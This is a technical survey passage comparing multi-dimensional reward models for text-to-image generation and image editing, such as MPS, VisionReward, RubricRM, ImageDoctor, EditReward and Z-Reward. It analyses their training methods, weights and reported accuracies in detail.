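The mask raises accuracy on detail by 26 points, on aesthetics by 12 and on prompt faithfulness by 11. Without the mask, the model has no input that specifies the dimension, so it gives the same score for all four dimensions. The experiment therefore mainly shows that four scores fit four sets of labels better than one score does. It does not establish that hiding irrelevant words makes a model much better at judging hands and faces.

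A separate model trained only on detail labels reaches 76.81%, so the labels account for 18 of the 26 points. The other 8 come from training on all the dimensions together. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the additional labels help the shared model generalise, which is plausible because each pair then provides four judgements to learn from. They did not test whether the mask is the best way to specify the dimension, for example by comparing it with a simpler shared network that has four output layers, one for each dimension.

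The mask raises accuracy on overall preference only from 74.11% to 74.24%, a difference that could easily be chance. MPS is 4.7 points more accurate than the original PickScore on this measure. Retraining on MHP accounts for 1.1 of those points, cross-attention for 3.5 and the mask for 0.1. A pooled scorer with cross-attention and the same training data could therefore achieve almost all of the improvement.

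The results for the separate models offer slightly more support for learning several qualities. The joint model is 0.7 points more accurate on overall preference than a model trained on overall labels alone. However, the version without a mask, which produces only one score, is also 0.6 points more accurate than that model. Zhang and colleagues report one accuracy for each version and don't report how much it varies between runs, so differences this small are weak evidence.

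Overall preference is the hardest of the four labels to predict, even though the raters' instructions tied it to the other three. Suppose the overall winner were always the image that won on at least two of the three qualities, and a model predicted each quality correctly 84% of the time, with independent errors. A majority vote of its predictions would be right in about 93% of pairs in which one image won on all three qualities, and in about 75% of pairs in which the qualities were split two to one. MPS's accuracy on overall preference is 74%, at the bottom of this range. Its errors are unlikely to be independent, so this is only a rough guide, but it suggests that the overall labels depend on more than how many qualities each image won on. Raters may have weighed the qualities differently, or may have had preferences that none of the three covers.

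A more direct test would be to predict the overall choice from the three separate scores and compare the result with MPS's own overall score. Zhang and colleagues do not report such a test. Their results strongly support using separate scores to find out what is wrong with an image, but offer very little support for using them to predict which image people will choose.

A single score can also predict separate qualities better than these experiments suggest. *HPSv3++* has one output, but on its own test set it picks the winner on aesthetics in 79.1% of pairs and on prompt faithfulness in 88.1%. That test is easier than MHP in one respect, because the researchers removed every pair in which both HPSv3 and another vision-language model disagreed with the human label. They also count anatomy and realistic texture as part of aesthetics, so a beautiful image with a malformed hand gets only one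 aesthetics label in their data, whereas it would get conflicting labels in MHP.

### Results on other datasets

Zhang and colleagues also tested MPS on two older datasets of overall choices. On the ImageReward test set, MPS reached 67.5%, compared with 65.7% for HPS v2. On the test set of HPD v2, the dataset behind HPS v2, MPS reached 83.5% and HPS v2 83.3%, a difference of only about 30 of the roughly 15,300 pairs. Some of the weaker scorers' HPD v2 results differ from those in *Human Preference Score v2*. For example, Zhang and colleagues report 73.1% for HPS, compared with 77.6% in the earlier paper, and 71.2% for CLIP, compared with 65.1%.

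Later tests by other groups are less favourable. Ma and colleagues report 63.1% for MPS on Pick-a-Pic, compared with 70.5% for PickScore and 63.8% for HPS v2, though PickScore had an advantage because its training data came from the same application. On the HPSv3 test set, which includes newer generators and real photographs, MPS scored 64.3%, about a point below PickScore and HPS v2. Ma and colleagues give the same figures for MPS on ImageReward and HPD v2 as Zhang and colleagues, so they may have copied those results rather than reproduced them. On MonetBench, a test set from Xu and colleagues' work on VisionReward, MPS picked the preferred image in only 50.7% of pairs without ties.

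MPS falls by about 19 points between HPD v2 and the HPSv3 test set. The images probably matter more than noisier labels, which are an unlikely explanation because people agreed with each other more in the HPSv3 data than in HPD v2. MPS was trained on images from generators such as Stable Diffusion 1.5 and XL, whose faults and styles differ from those of newer systems. Smaller differences between images may also play a part, since both people and models find unequal pairs easier to judge. *Human Preference Score v2* reports that raters agreed on 93% of comparisons between Stable Diffusion 2.0 and the much weaker GLIDE, but on only 65% of those between Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.0.

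All of these outside tests used overall preferences, so none checked MPS's most impressive result, its 85% accuracy on detail. Zhang and colleagues said they would make the model and dataset public, but they initially released only a version of MPS trained on overall preference.

Other researchers still use MPS to evaluate image generators. *CRAFT* (2026) includes it to check whether improvements carry over to a measure not used in its training. *Multi-dimensional Preference Alignment by Conditioning Reward Itself* (2025) reports MPS in a single column alongside five other automatic scores, which treats it as another pooled score.

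## Scores built from checklists of yes-or-no questions

MPS computes its overall score separately from its scores for aesthetics, detail and prompt faithfulness, so nobody can trace the overall score back to them. Xu and colleagues' VisionReward builds its overall score from the answers to 61 yes-or-no questions. A developer can therefore see which answers put one image ahead of another.

### From answers to a score

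The questions come from graded scales. For example, annotators rated each image's clarity as completely blurry, blurry, ordinary, clear or very clear. Xu and colleagues turned these five levels into four questions, one for each step up: is the image better than completely blurry, is it better than blurry, is it clear, and is it very clear? An ordinary image gets a yes to the first two questions and a no to the last two.

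The annotators labelled 48,000 images, which produced about 3 million answers. Their guide gave more than ten examples for each judgement, and their answers were consistent 89.3% of the time. Xu and colleagues then trained CogVLM2, a vision-language model, to answer the questions. They used only 97,680 of the human answers, chosen so that each question had about as many yeses as noes.

The reward for an image is a weighted sum:

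R = Σ w_i x_i

Here x_i is 1 if the answer to question i is yes and 0 if it is no, and w_i is the question's weight. To find the weights, Xu and colleagues took 44,000 pairs in which people had already chosen between two images, 24,000 from HPD v2 and 20,000 from the ImageReward data. For each pair they subtracted one image's answers from the other's and fitted a logistic regression:

P(first image preferred) = sigmoid(Σ w_i Δx_i)

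The sum inside the sigmoid is the gap between the two images' rewards. This is the Bradley–Terry model again, except that the score has to be a weighted sum of answers. A question with the same answer for both images cancels out.

A few questions only establish whether the image contains a body, a face, hands, a background or lighting. They have no weight of their own but determine which other questions apply, so VisionReward scores hands only in images that contain them.

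The following example uses weights from Xu and colleagues, but the two images and their answers are invented. Both images get the same answers to all the other questions.

| Dimension | Question | Weight | Image A | Image B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Composition | Is the main subject prominent? | 0.131 | Yes | No |
| Composition | Is the image not monotonous? | 0.211 | Yes | No |
| Quality | Is the image very clear? | 0.051 | Yes | No |
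| Fidelity | Does the face avoid serious errors? | 0.077 | No | Yes |

Each dimension's subtotal is the sum of the weights of the questions answered yes. On these questions, image A gets 0.342 for composition, 0.051 for quality and 0 for fidelity. Image B gets 0 for composition and quality and 0.077 for fidelity. Image A leads by 0.316 in total, which corresponds to a 58% probability that a person would choose it. The subtotals show that image A wins on composition despite a badly malformed face. Xu and colleagues leave out mixed pairs like this one when they train a generator.

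A subtotal measures how much a dimension adds to the reward, not how well the image did on that dimension. The composition weights add up to 1.27 and the quality weights to only 0.41, so a subtotal of 0.4 is nearly perfect for quality but poor for composition.

### The learned weights

The question of whether the image shows what the prompt describes has a weight of 2.354, more than all the other weights combined (2.244). VQAScore, a separate model that rates how well an image matches a text, answers this question instead of CogVLM2. Xu and colleagues do not specify whether they round VQAScore's output to a yes or a no. If they keep it as a fraction, a difference of 0.2 in VQAScore changes the reward by only 0.47.

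A question's weight is also a poor measure of how closely its answers match people's choices. The prompt question has a correlation of 0.297 with human preference. The question about avoiding blur has almost the same correlation, 0.284, but its weight is only 0.065. A blurry image is often also fragmented or hard to recognise, so the weight for predicting that people will reject it is divided among several related questions. The prompt question has no near-duplicates, so its weight isn't divided in this way.

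This overlap also made some weights negative in the regression, even though Xu and colleagues worded every question so that a yes should make an image more appealing. They set negative weights to zero after each pass through the data and repeated the process until the weights stopped changing. Of the 55 questions that could have had a weight, 27 ended up with zero, including all four about whether the details look realistic. A developer who cares about realistic detail would have to add those weights by hand.

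*AutoRubric-T2I*, which also fits a logistic regression to checklist answers, provides some evidence for removing negative weights. Allowing only positive weights raised accuracy on an outside test by 0.9 points in one experiment and 1.4 in another.

Overlap does not explain everything, though. Xu and colleagues describe the correlations between the answers and human preference as positive, but seven of those they list are slightly negative: beautiful backgrounds, very distinct lighting, beautiful and very beautiful lighting, beautiful and very beautiful faces, and perfect hands. The strongest is only −0.055, so either these qualities hardly affected people's choices or the model judged them badly.

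The model does worse than guessing on two questions about hands. It is right only 25.8% of the time on whether hands are essentially correct, and 38.0% of the time on whether they avoid obvious errors. Both questions have a weight of zero, as does the one about serious errors, and only perfect hands earn any points. A hand with a slightly crooked finger therefore gets the same score as a mangled one.

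The main practical benefit of a checklist is that a developer can find the faulty questions, retrain the model on them and fit the weights again. A pooled scorer with the same weakness would rank some images wrongly without showing why. Most of the other answers are more reliable. On a test of four dimensions with broader versions of the questions, VisionReward's accuracy ranged from 78.8% for composition to 83.9% for safety, while GPT-4o's ranged from 61.9% to 73.1%.

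The published scores are hard to check. Xu and colleagues list weights for 60 questions instead of 61, apparently because the full checklist repeats the question about whether there is any lighting. More seriously, they report average subtotals of 0.550 for quality and −0.008 for safety on images from the generator SDXL. The listed weights can't produce either number, because the quality weights add up to 0.41 and no weight is negative. The subtotals probably come from a different set of weights or a different scale.

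### Accuracy on HPD v2 and MonetBench

The table shows preference accuracy as a percentage. The middle column includes pairs that people rated as ties, and the last column leaves them out.

| Scorer | HPD v2 | MonetBench with ties | MonetBench without ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | 74.0 | 48.8 | 56.5 |
| PickScore | 79.8 | 49.8 | 57.6 |
| HPS v2 | 83.3 | 48.4 | 55.6 |
| MPS | 83.5 | 44.2 | 50.7 |
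| VQAScore | 69.7 | 49.4 | 56.5 |
| VisionReward | 81.7 | 51.8 | 59.5 |

On HPD v2, VisionReward scores 1.6 points below HPS v2 and 1.8 below MPS. The test is large enough that these gaps are unlikely to be due to chance. HPS v2 had the advantage of training on data from the same collection, but VisionReward also learned its weights partly from HPD v2.

Xu and colleagues built MonetBench themselves. They sorted 4,038 existing prompts by content and type of difficulty, then had a language model write 1,000 new ones in similar proportions. For the image test, they used 500 pairs of images, all generated by SDXL. Images from the same generator are often similar in quality, which helps explain why every scorer does much worse on this test than on HPD v2.

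VisionReward leads on MonetBench, but with 500 pairs the standard error of its accuracy is about 2.2 points, and larger when ties are left out. Its 1.9-point lead over PickScore could easily be chance, though its 8.8-point lead over MPS is much harder to explain by chance.

The labels also hide disagreement among annotators, who rated each pair from 1 to 5, where 3 meant no preference. The researchers averaged these ratings, so strong but opposite preferences can count as a tie.

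In VQAScore's results, adding the rest of the checklist raises accuracy by 12 points on HPD v2 but by only 3 on MonetBench. Xu and colleagues also found that accuracy rose as they added questions, but stayed high when they removed those with the smallest weights. A much shorter list would probably work almost as well if somebody knew which questions to keep.

The regression needs little data. Accuracy on HPD v2 was 77.6% with 200 human choices and 81.3% with 4,000, and it did not improve with 8,000. Most of the labelling therefore goes into teaching the model to answer the questions, while fitting new weights takes comparatively few labels.

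### Why the weights are averages

VisionReward separates the qualities of an image but pools the judgments of its raters. Suppose 60 of 100 raters give beauty a weight of 3 and prompt faithfulness a weight of 1, while the other 40 have the opposite weights. If they all compare a beautiful but unfaithful image with a plain but faithful one, the larger group chooses the beautiful image 88% of the time and the smaller group 12% of the time, which makes 58% overall.

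Suppose we fit a single regression to everyone's choices, using equal numbers of pairs that differ only in beauty, only in faithfulness, or in both, with each image better on one. The regression gives beauty a weight of about 1.8 and faithfulness about 1.5. These weights predict the overall vote well, but nobody in the example values the two qualities so evenly.

VisionReward's weights average over different instructions as well as different tastes. The ImageReward annotators followed rules that usually put harmlessness above matching the prompt, but VisionReward's safety questions have a combined weight of only 0.027. Few of the images in the 44,000 pairs may have been harmful, which would give the regression little data for estimating the safety weights.

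Because the answers and the weights are separate, a developer could keep the same questions and fit new weights to one group's choices. Xu and colleagues did not test this. Their result with 200 choices is encouraging, but those choices came from a mixed group of raters.

### Criteria written for each prompt

A fixed checklist applies the same standards to every prompt. In VisionReward, dark colours lower an image's score by up to 0.15 points even if the prompt asks for a street at midnight. *RubricRM* (Kan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a vision-language model to write new criteria for each prompt.

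RubricRM receives a prompt and two images. It writes three to five criteria, gives them weights that add up to 100%, and describes what the scores from 0 to 4 mean. It then scores both images on every criterion and picks the one with the higher weighted total.

In one published example, the prompt asks for a flooded cranberry bog with red berries and geese flying in a V. RubricRM gives content and realism weights of 30% each, and composition and logical consistency 20% each. The first image gets a 4 on everything, for a total of 4.00. The second gets 2, 1, 1 and 0, for a total of 1.10. RubricRM's comments show that it penalised the odd horizontal stripes in the water three times, under content, composition and logical consistency, although its instructions require each criterion to cover a distinct aspect.

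The model learned this format from Gemini 3.1 Pro. Kan and colleagues gave Gemini the prompt, the images and the human choice, and had it write criteria, weights and scores that fitted the choice. They discarded any example in which the weighted total was higher for the image the human had not chosen. This check barely constrains the weights. In the cranberry example, the first image wins on every criterion, so any weights would pass. RubricRM's weights therefore come mainly from Gemini's judgement, whereas VisionReward's come from a regression on human choices.

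In a second stage, Kan and colleagues used reinforcement learning to improve the scores. For each criterion, they rewarded the model based on how closely the gap between its scores for the two images matched the gap in Gemini's example. If Gemini scored the images 4 and 0 and the model scored them 1 and 0, the model ranked them correctly but underestimated the gap by 3 points out of a possible 8, so its reward was 0.625 instead of 1. Ranking them in the wrong order cut the reward by a further 90%.

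The table gives preference accuracy on three tests. MMRB2 has 1,000 pairs and GenAI-Bench has about 1,700. The third is a verified version of GenAI-Bench, which keeps only the pairs where three experts agreed with each other and with the original label.

| Scorer | MMRB2 | GenAI-Bench | GenAI-Bench, verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74.4 | 73.9 | 84.8 |
| RubricRM (9B) | 72.0 | 74.1 | 84.5 |
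| UnifiedReward-Flex | 69.2 | 73.4 | 84.2 |
| HPSv3 | 60.2 | 70.9 | 81.0 |
| PickScore | 57.6 | 70.0 | 79.2 |
| HPS v2 | 55.0 | 68.8 | 78.1 |

RubricRM is far ahead of the pooled scorers on MMRB2 and about 3 points ahead of HPSv3 on the other two tests. Its lead over UnifiedReward-Flex, which adapts its reasoning to the prompt without setting explicit weights, is within sampling error on both versions of GenAI-Bench. The comparison does not include VisionReward or MPS.

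Kan and colleagues also trained the same base model on the same pairs with only the human choice as the target. Before the reinforcement learning stage, the version with written criteria was 1.9 to 3.9 points more accurate than this one. The experiment can't show whether the improvement comes from adapting the criteria to the prompt or just from writing out a judgement before choosing. A model that wrote out scores on a fixed list would have been a better comparison.

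The criteria vary more than the accuracy suggests. When Kan and colleagues had RubricRM write five sets of criteria for the same prompt, the average similarity between sets was 0.763, compared with 0.563 for prompts of different types. The weights of matching criteria differed by 0.102 on average. They consider this difference in weights small, but it can change which image wins. Suppose one image scores 4 for beauty and 2 for faithfulness, and another scores 3 for both. If beauty has a weight of 55% and faithfulness 45%, the first image wins by 3.1 to 3.0. With the weights reversed, it loses by 2.9 to 3.0.

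The criteria also depend on which model writes them. When Kan and colleagues gave Gemini, Claude and GPT models the same images and the same human choice, the average overlap between two models' criteria was only 0.534, so several explanations can evidently fit one choice. Kan and colleagues warn against treating RubricRM's criteria as objective standards or as a guaranteed account of what caused its decision.

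### Criteria stated in free text

*Omni-Reward* (Jin, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) lets a person state the criterion. One of its models takes a sentence such as "the face should be symmetrical" along with the prompt and the image, and returns a score for that criterion. It works much like MPS, but takes a full sentence instead of a list of words. The researchers trained it on ordinary preference data and on pairs of images for which GPT-4o had written a criterion and picked the image that satisfied it better.

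They also built a test that covers text, images, video, audio and 3D objects. Three doctoral students wrote the criteria and judged which output met each one better. The text-to-image part has 509 items. Each image pair has 7.6 criteria on average, so these items probably come from only about 70 pairs.

On images, the model's accuracy is 67.1% when ties are left out, lower than PickScore's 69.6% and HPS v2's 73.7%. HPS v2 is the most accurate of the 37 models tested, although its developers trained it on overall preference and not to follow a stated criterion. Some of the test images come from the collection behind HPS v2, which may have helped it. The result also suggests that the image people prefer overall usually wins on the individual criteria, so this test is a weak measure of whether a model follows a stated criterion.

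The extra training data with stated criteria did not help with images either. A version trained only on ordinary preferences reached 68.0% on them. Across all types of output, however, the extra data raised average accuracy from 65.9% to 73.7%, so the method seems to work better on outputs other than images.

Jin, Yuan and colleagues tested more directly whether models follow a criterion. They recorded which output a model preferred when given no criterion, then selected the cases in which the stated criterion favoured the other output. Accuracy in these cases was 26.3% lower for GPT-4o-mini and 18.5% lower for Claude 3.5 Sonnet than when the criterion matched the model's preference. These averages cover all types of output, but they suggest that a model's general preference can override the user's instructions.

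People sometimes disagree even when the criterion is precise. Each item named exactly what to judge, but the researchers removed 15% of them because the three students could not agree.

### Comparing scores when the criteria change

VisionReward applies the same questions and weights to every image, so a developer can rank a hundred images for one prompt by scoring each of them once. RubricRM's totals can't be used this way because its criteria can differ between pairs. If one pair of images gets criteria about lighting and another gets criteria about anatomy, a 3.2 from the first comparison and a 2.9 from the second are on different scales. The developer has to compare images in pairs, and eight images make 28 pairs. The changing criteria may also lead RubricRM to choose in cycles, preferring image A to B, B to C, and C to A. Su and colleagues left a different pairwise model out of their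 best-of-n and reinforcement learning experiments because needing a second image made it unwieldy.

Kan and colleagues kept the criteria fixed during RubricRM's reinforcement learning because scores based on different criteria would not have been directly comparable. That stage therefore improved how the model applies criteria but did not directly train it to choose better ones.

Scores from Omni-Reward's scoring model can't be compared across criteria. Its Bradley–Terry training depends only on the difference between two outputs' scores on the same criterion, so an image that scores 5 for symmetry and 3 for colour isn't necessarily better at symmetry than at colour.

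A compromise is to write the questions once for each prompt and reuse them for every image. *Arena-T2I Hard* (2026) does this for prompt faithfulness and uses the share of yes answers as the score. It also links questions that depend on each other, so if the prompt asks for a red boat and the image has no boat, the question about its colour automatically gets a no. The questions have no explicit weights, but an object counts for more when the prompt describes it in more detail, because more questions get a no if it is missing. Ban and colleagues used this method to prepare 182,000 questions for 10,000 prompts before they trained a generator.

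*RubricRL* (2025) similarly averages yes-or-no scores on criteria written for the prompt, but its criteria can also cover aesthetics. *Think Before You Score* (2026) has the model write a list of 8 to 14 points and score one image against it in the same response. The model can therefore score two images for the same prompt against different lists, unless the developer saves and reuses the first list.

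AutoRubric-T2I again uses one list for all prompts, but learns the questions as well as the weights. A vision-language model proposes criteria based on pairs of images that people have judged, and the regression discards those that add little. The procedure then finds pairs that the current list ranks wrongly and generates new criteria to correct those rankings. Each answer is the probability the model assigns to "yes", which produces fewer ties than a plain yes or no.

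The final list comes from only 256 pairs, but an existing reward model helped select them, so the method relies indirectly on many more human choices. With Qwen3-VL-8B answering the questions, the method scored 62.5% on MMRB2, compared with 59.4% for HPSv3 in the same experiment. On HPSv3's own test set, it scored 63.9%, well below HPSv3's 74.0%.

RubricRM scores 72.0% on MMRB2, 9.5 points higher than AutoRubric-T2I with Qwen3-VL-8B. About half of that gap may come from RubricRM's newer base model, which was already 5 points more accurate than Qwen3-VL-8B before training. RubricRM also processes both images at once, which probably helps. Writing new criteria for every prompt therefore probably adds much less than 9.5 points, and it requires giving up a common scale.

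## Rating each quality with a vision-language model

A model can rate a whole quality directly, for example by giving an image 4 out of 5 for plausibility, instead of answering a checklist of small questions about it. Most recent scorers of this kind are vision-language models, which can already recognize much of what an image shows before they are trained to rate images.

### Four scores and two maps

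Liang and colleagues trained an early version in 2023 on the 16,000 training images in RichHF-18K. Their model predicts everything their raters recorded: the four scores, a heatmap of artefacts, a heatmap of conflicts with the prompt, and the prompt words that the image doesn't match.

The model turns the image into patch vectors and the prompt into token vectors, then updates each vector using information from all the others. It arranges the patch vectors back into a grid to produce the heatmaps and scores. A text decoder repeats the prompt and marks each word that doesn't match the image, such as "yellow" in "a yellow cat" when the image shows a black cat.

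Liang and colleagues tried two designs. One had a separate output layer for each score and each heatmap. The other put the name of the desired output in front of the prompt, so a single layer could produce all four scores. Both predicted the scores about equally well, but naming the output raised the correlation between predicted and human artefact maps from 0.43 to 0.56.

When the output was named, the model's scores correlated with the average human ratings at 0.69 for plausibility, 0.60 for aesthetics and 0.47 for prompt faithfulness. The model was also poor at finding mismatched words. It caught 34% of them, and the raters had also marked 61% of the words it marked. Some of the error comes from the labels, since the three raters' scores differed by more than one point on about 15% of images.

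### ImageDoctor

In *ImageDoctor*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a vision-language model with 3 billion parameters on the same data. The model first draws boxes around regions that may contain faults, then writes an analysis of the image, and then gives the four scores and two heatmaps.

Training had three stages. The model first learned to predict the scores directly, then learned the full sequence from worked examples. Guo and colleagues made these examples by turning the human heatmaps into boxes and having Gemini 2.5 Flash write the analysis. They gave Gemini the human scores and the marked faults, so it was explaining a known answer, much as it did when it wrote criteria for RubricRM.

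The last stage was reinforcement learning, which rewarded the model for scores and heatmaps close to the human ones. It also rewarded boxes that covered the marked faults, included little else and did not overlap.

The table shows each model's correlation with the human ratings on the RichHF-18K test set. The fine-tuned CLIP model comes from Liang and colleagues.

| Score | CLIP, fine-tuned | RichHF predictor | ImageDoctor |
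|---|---|---|---|
| Plausibility | 0.390 | 0.693 | 0.727 |
| Aesthetics | 0.357 | 0.600 | 0.681 |
| Prompt faithfulness | 0.398 | 0.474 | 0.808 |
| Overall | 0.353 | 0.580 | 0.745 |

Most of the improvement is in prompt faithfulness, while plausibility hardly changes. One would expect this from a model that already connects text with images. The pattern is similar in *OneReward* (2025), which uses one vision-language model to compare edited images on several dimensions. The model's accuracy on prompt faithfulness exceeds 80% for filling in and extending images, but visual quality is harder for it to judge.

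ImageDoctor is barely better than the 2023 model at locating faults. The correlation for artefact maps rose from 0.556 to 0.571, and for maps of conflicts with the prompt from 0.212 to 0.225. The model can therefore judge fairly well whether an image follows the prompt without marking the same places people did. This mismatch is partly due to the human maps, which are unreliable for missing objects.

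About half of ImageDoctor's gain over the 2023 RichHF predictor came before it was trained to reason. Predicting scores directly raised the average correlation from 0.586 to 0.660. The worked examples then raised it to 0.720, and reinforcement learning to 0.741. Leaving out the boxes in the second stage reduced the correlation only to 0.714, and leaving out the written analysis reduced it to 0.708. A version with neither, also trained on the heatmaps, reached 0.655. Either the boxes or the analysis alone seems to provide most of the benefit, perhaps because both make the model focus on particular faults before it gives a score.

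### A mean and a variance for each quality

Edited images need a different kind of judgement because they should follow an instruction without changing the rest of the original. In *EditReward*, Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained a scorer for this task on about 200,000 pairs. Experts rated each edit from 1 to 4 on instruction following and on visual quality, which combines plausibility, artefacts and aesthetics.

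EditReward outputs a mean and a variance for each of two qualities, instruction following and visual quality. It describes each edit with two bell curves, whereas HPSv3 uses one for overall preference. An edit could have a high mean and low variance for instruction following but a lower mean and higher variance for visual quality.

During training, a combination rule merges the two means into one. The model then calculates the probability that people prefer one edit to the other, taking the variances into account, and the loss compares this probability with a single preference label. Taken literally, this formula does not determine which output represents which quality, because swapping the two means for every image would leave their average, and therefore the loss, unchanged.

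Separate prompts for the two qualities could solve this problem. Wu and colleagues publish such prompts, but the one for instruction following begins by asking the model to judge visual quality and realism, probably because of a copying error. Their main results measure agreement with overall judgements, so it is hard to tell how well each output reflects the quality it is meant to measure.

The treatment of ties has a similar weakness. Suppose edit A gets 4 for instruction following and 2 for visual quality, while edit B gets 3 for both. Both total 6. Wu and colleagues turn this tie into two training examples, one in which A wins and one in which B wins. They argue that these opposite labels force the model to learn the trade-off between the two qualities.

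If p is the predicted probability that people prefer A overall, the loss on the two examples is:

L = −log p − log(1 − p)

This loss is lowest when p = 0.5 and is exactly twice the loss for an ordinary tie that gives each image half a vote. The two examples would teach the model which edit is better on each dimension only if each label applied to its own dimension, but the published loss applies both labels to the combined score. The model can fit both examples by giving the edits similar combined means, or nearly fit them by making the curves very wide.

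Wu and colleagues tested this treatment of ties only while also increasing the training data from 130,000 to 200,000 pairs. Accuracy on GenAI-Bench's editing pairs rose from 62.2% to 64.0%, but the score on their own test fell from 37.8% to 36.8%. The extra data alone could explain the improvement.

The variances are also a doubtful measure of disagreement between experts, because only one expert rated each training image. A wide curve may still mean that an edit is hard to rank. Across all the data with repeated ratings, Krippendorff's alpha (0 for chance agreement, 1 for perfect agreement) was 0.67 for instruction following and 0.60 for visual quality. Experts therefore disagreed somewhat more about visual quality, as Wu and colleagues had expected.

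With a stronger base model, EditReward reached 65.7% on GenAI-Bench, compared with 59.6% for GPT-5. On Wu and colleagues' own test, it scored 38.4% and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 38.0%. They also found that EditReward overrates bright, saturated edits. In one example, it gave 3.8 out of 4 to an image that experts rated 2.0.

### Z-Reward's probabilities over ratings

Z-Reward, which Jin and colleagues introduced in June 2026, outputs a score distribution for each of its four dimensions. A teacher model with 27 billion parameters works out the ratings, and a student model with 9 billion reproduces them with less compute.

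The teacher receives a prompt, an image and the name of a dimension. It writes out its reasoning and then gives a rating. A language model assigns a probability to every token it could write next, so Jin and colleagues read off the probabilities of all the rating levels at that point, including those the teacher does not write. The score is the expectation of this distribution:

μ = Σ s · q(s)

Here s is a rating level and q(s) is its probability. The following example uses invented probabilities and only whole-number levels, although the human ratings also include half points.

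| Rating level | Probability for image A | Probability for image B |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Expected score | 3.8 | 4.2 |

The most probable rating is 4 for both images, so they would tie if the model wrote down a single rating for each. B's expected score, however, is 0.4 higher. Expected scores also help during training, because two answers that would both round to 4 can receive different rewards. Jin and colleagues found that calculating rewards from the expected score instead of the written rating improved accuracy with both reinforcement learning methods they tried.

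The expected score μ still discards part of the distribution. An image with a probability of 0.5 on 3 and 0.5 on 5 has an expected score of 4, and so does an image with a probability of 1 on 4. A developer who ranks images by μ therefore treats the two as equal.

Su and colleagues tested a simpler method, in which they asked a vision-language model whether the picture was a good image of the prompt and used the probability of "Yes" as the score. Training these probabilities on human choices preserved much more of the model's visual understanding than adding a new output layer, but preference accuracy was about 2 percentage points lower. Z-Reward learns from ratings and chooses among several levels, so its accuracy may not suffer in the same way.

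### How the teacher and student learn

The human raters had an illustrated guide that would be hard to give the model, since it would take up at least 307,000 tokens. They could also compare several images for the same prompt, while the finished scorer sees only one. Jin and colleagues therefore trained the teacher to reproduce the human ratings without showing it the guide.

Each training example contains two images for the same prompt and their human ratings on one dimension. The teacher produces several pieces of reasoning for each image, each with its own score distribution. Reinforcement learning rewards expected scores that are close to the human ratings:

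reward = 1 − |μ − human rating| / 4

The 4 is the distance between the lowest and highest ratings. A similar reward compares the gap between the two expected scores with the gap between the two human ratings. Two further losses train the distribution more directly. One increases the probability of the level the human chose, and the other penalises errors in the gap.

Suppose the human ratings are 4.5 and 3.5, and the teacher's expected scores are 4.2 and 3.8. Each score is off by 0.3, which gives a reward of 0.925. The gap between the teacher's scores is 0.4 when it should be 1, which gives a reward of 0.85. If the teacher's scores were 5 and 2, the gap would be 3 and the reward for the gap would fall to 0.5.

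Under the Bradley–Terry model, moving the scores apart would look like an improvement because the loss would fall from about 0.51 to 0.05. With mixed votes, as in the 60/40 example, widening the gap lowers the loss only up to a point, but if a pair has one fixed winner, the loss keeps falling as the gap grows.

*Think Before You Score* reports that, with a reward based on Bradley–Terry, the scores of preferred images kept rising and those of rejected images kept falling. Its solution is to stop increasing the reward once an image's score exceeds the other image's average by a set margin. Jin and colleagues go further and specify how large the gap should be, which they can do because they have ratings and not just choices.

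After training the teacher, Jin and colleagues have it rate images and train the student to match the teacher's rating distributions. The loss is KL(q_teacher ‖ q_student), which is zero when the two distributions are identical. The student receives the same prompt, image and dimension but writes no reasoning, so it needs only one output token per score, compared with about 750 for a model that reasons first.

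*WeLM-Image* (2026) uses a similar shortcut for aesthetics. It first trains a vision-language model to compare two images for the same prompt. It then trains a second model to score each image by itself, using the results of comparing that image with several others as the training target. *WeLM-Image* trains four separate scorers, for prompt faithfulness, aesthetics, text in the image and natural appearance, whereas Z-Reward uses one student for all its dimensions.

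Neither of Z-Reward's models provides a dependable explanation of its scores. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that the direct losses weaken the link between the teacher's reasoning and its rating in what they consider a minority of cases. The student gives no reasoning, so a developer can see that an image scored badly for plausibility but not which part of it, such as a hand or a shadow, was responsible. ImageDoctor's boxes would at least suggest where the problem is.

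### Z-Reward's accuracy

Jin and colleagues tested the models on their own held-out images. The table shows preference accuracy as a percentage, leaving out pairs that people scored equally. RewardDance is an earlier method, which they trained with explanations written by another model. GRPO is a form of reinforcement learning that compares several answers to the same question.

| Training method | 9B model | 27B model |
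|---|---|---|
| No training on ratings | 65.6 | 74.4 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 74.6 | 81.4 |
| RewardDance | 78.2 | 84.3 |
| GRPO | 77.0 | 86.0 |
| Z-Reward's teacher method | 84.0 | **89.6** |
| Teacher feedback on the student's reasoning | 83.1 | Not tested |
| Matching the teacher's probabilities | **88.6** | Not tested |

The student's 88.6% is only one point below the teacher's 89.6% and 14 points above plain fine-tuning of the same 9B model. It also beats the 81.4% from plain fine-tuning of the 27B model, so the student gained more than it would have from a larger model's capacity alone. The comparison with feedback on the student's reasoning suggests that a small model learns more from the teacher's final ratings than from corrections to its own chain of thought.

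It is less clear how much the probabilities themselves contribute, because Jin and colleagues did not train a student on the same images to match only the teacher's expected score. Such a student might have done nearly as well.

With the 27B model, the methods differ mainly on close pairs. When the human scores differed by more than half a point, the teacher was right 98.9% of the time, compared with 95.4% for the same model without any training on ratings. A developer who can run the large model and only needs to discard obviously worse images therefore gains little from the elaborate training. The 9B model improves much more on these easier pairs, from 75.0% without training to 84.0% with plain fine-tuning and 98.0% for the student.

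Accuracy within pairs also doesn't guarantee that the ratings mean the same thing from one prompt to another. RewardDance made the 9B model more accurate than plain fine-tuning did, but the model's correlation with the human scores fell slightly, from 0.530 to 0.518. The Z-Reward student improved on both measures, with a correlation of 0.739. Consistency across prompts matters for anyone who wants to set a minimum score, for example to reject every image rated below 3 for plausibility.

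### What the probabilities measure

Jin and colleagues describe Z-Reward's probabilities as the model's uncertainty over plausible ratings, and most training images have only one human rating. A distribution with 0.5 on 3 and 0.5 on 5 therefore should not be read as a forecast that half of all raters will give a 3 and half a 5.

One rating per image could still carry some information about disagreement between raters. If different people rated many similar images, a model trained to predict their ratings would learn to spread its probability over the range of answers. But that spread would also reflect the model's other uncertainty, such as whether a small hand has five fingers or six. The selection of raters and the illustrated guide also reduce differences of taste. The reinforcement learning rewards depend only on expected scores, so they don't train the model to reproduce the raters'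 spread.

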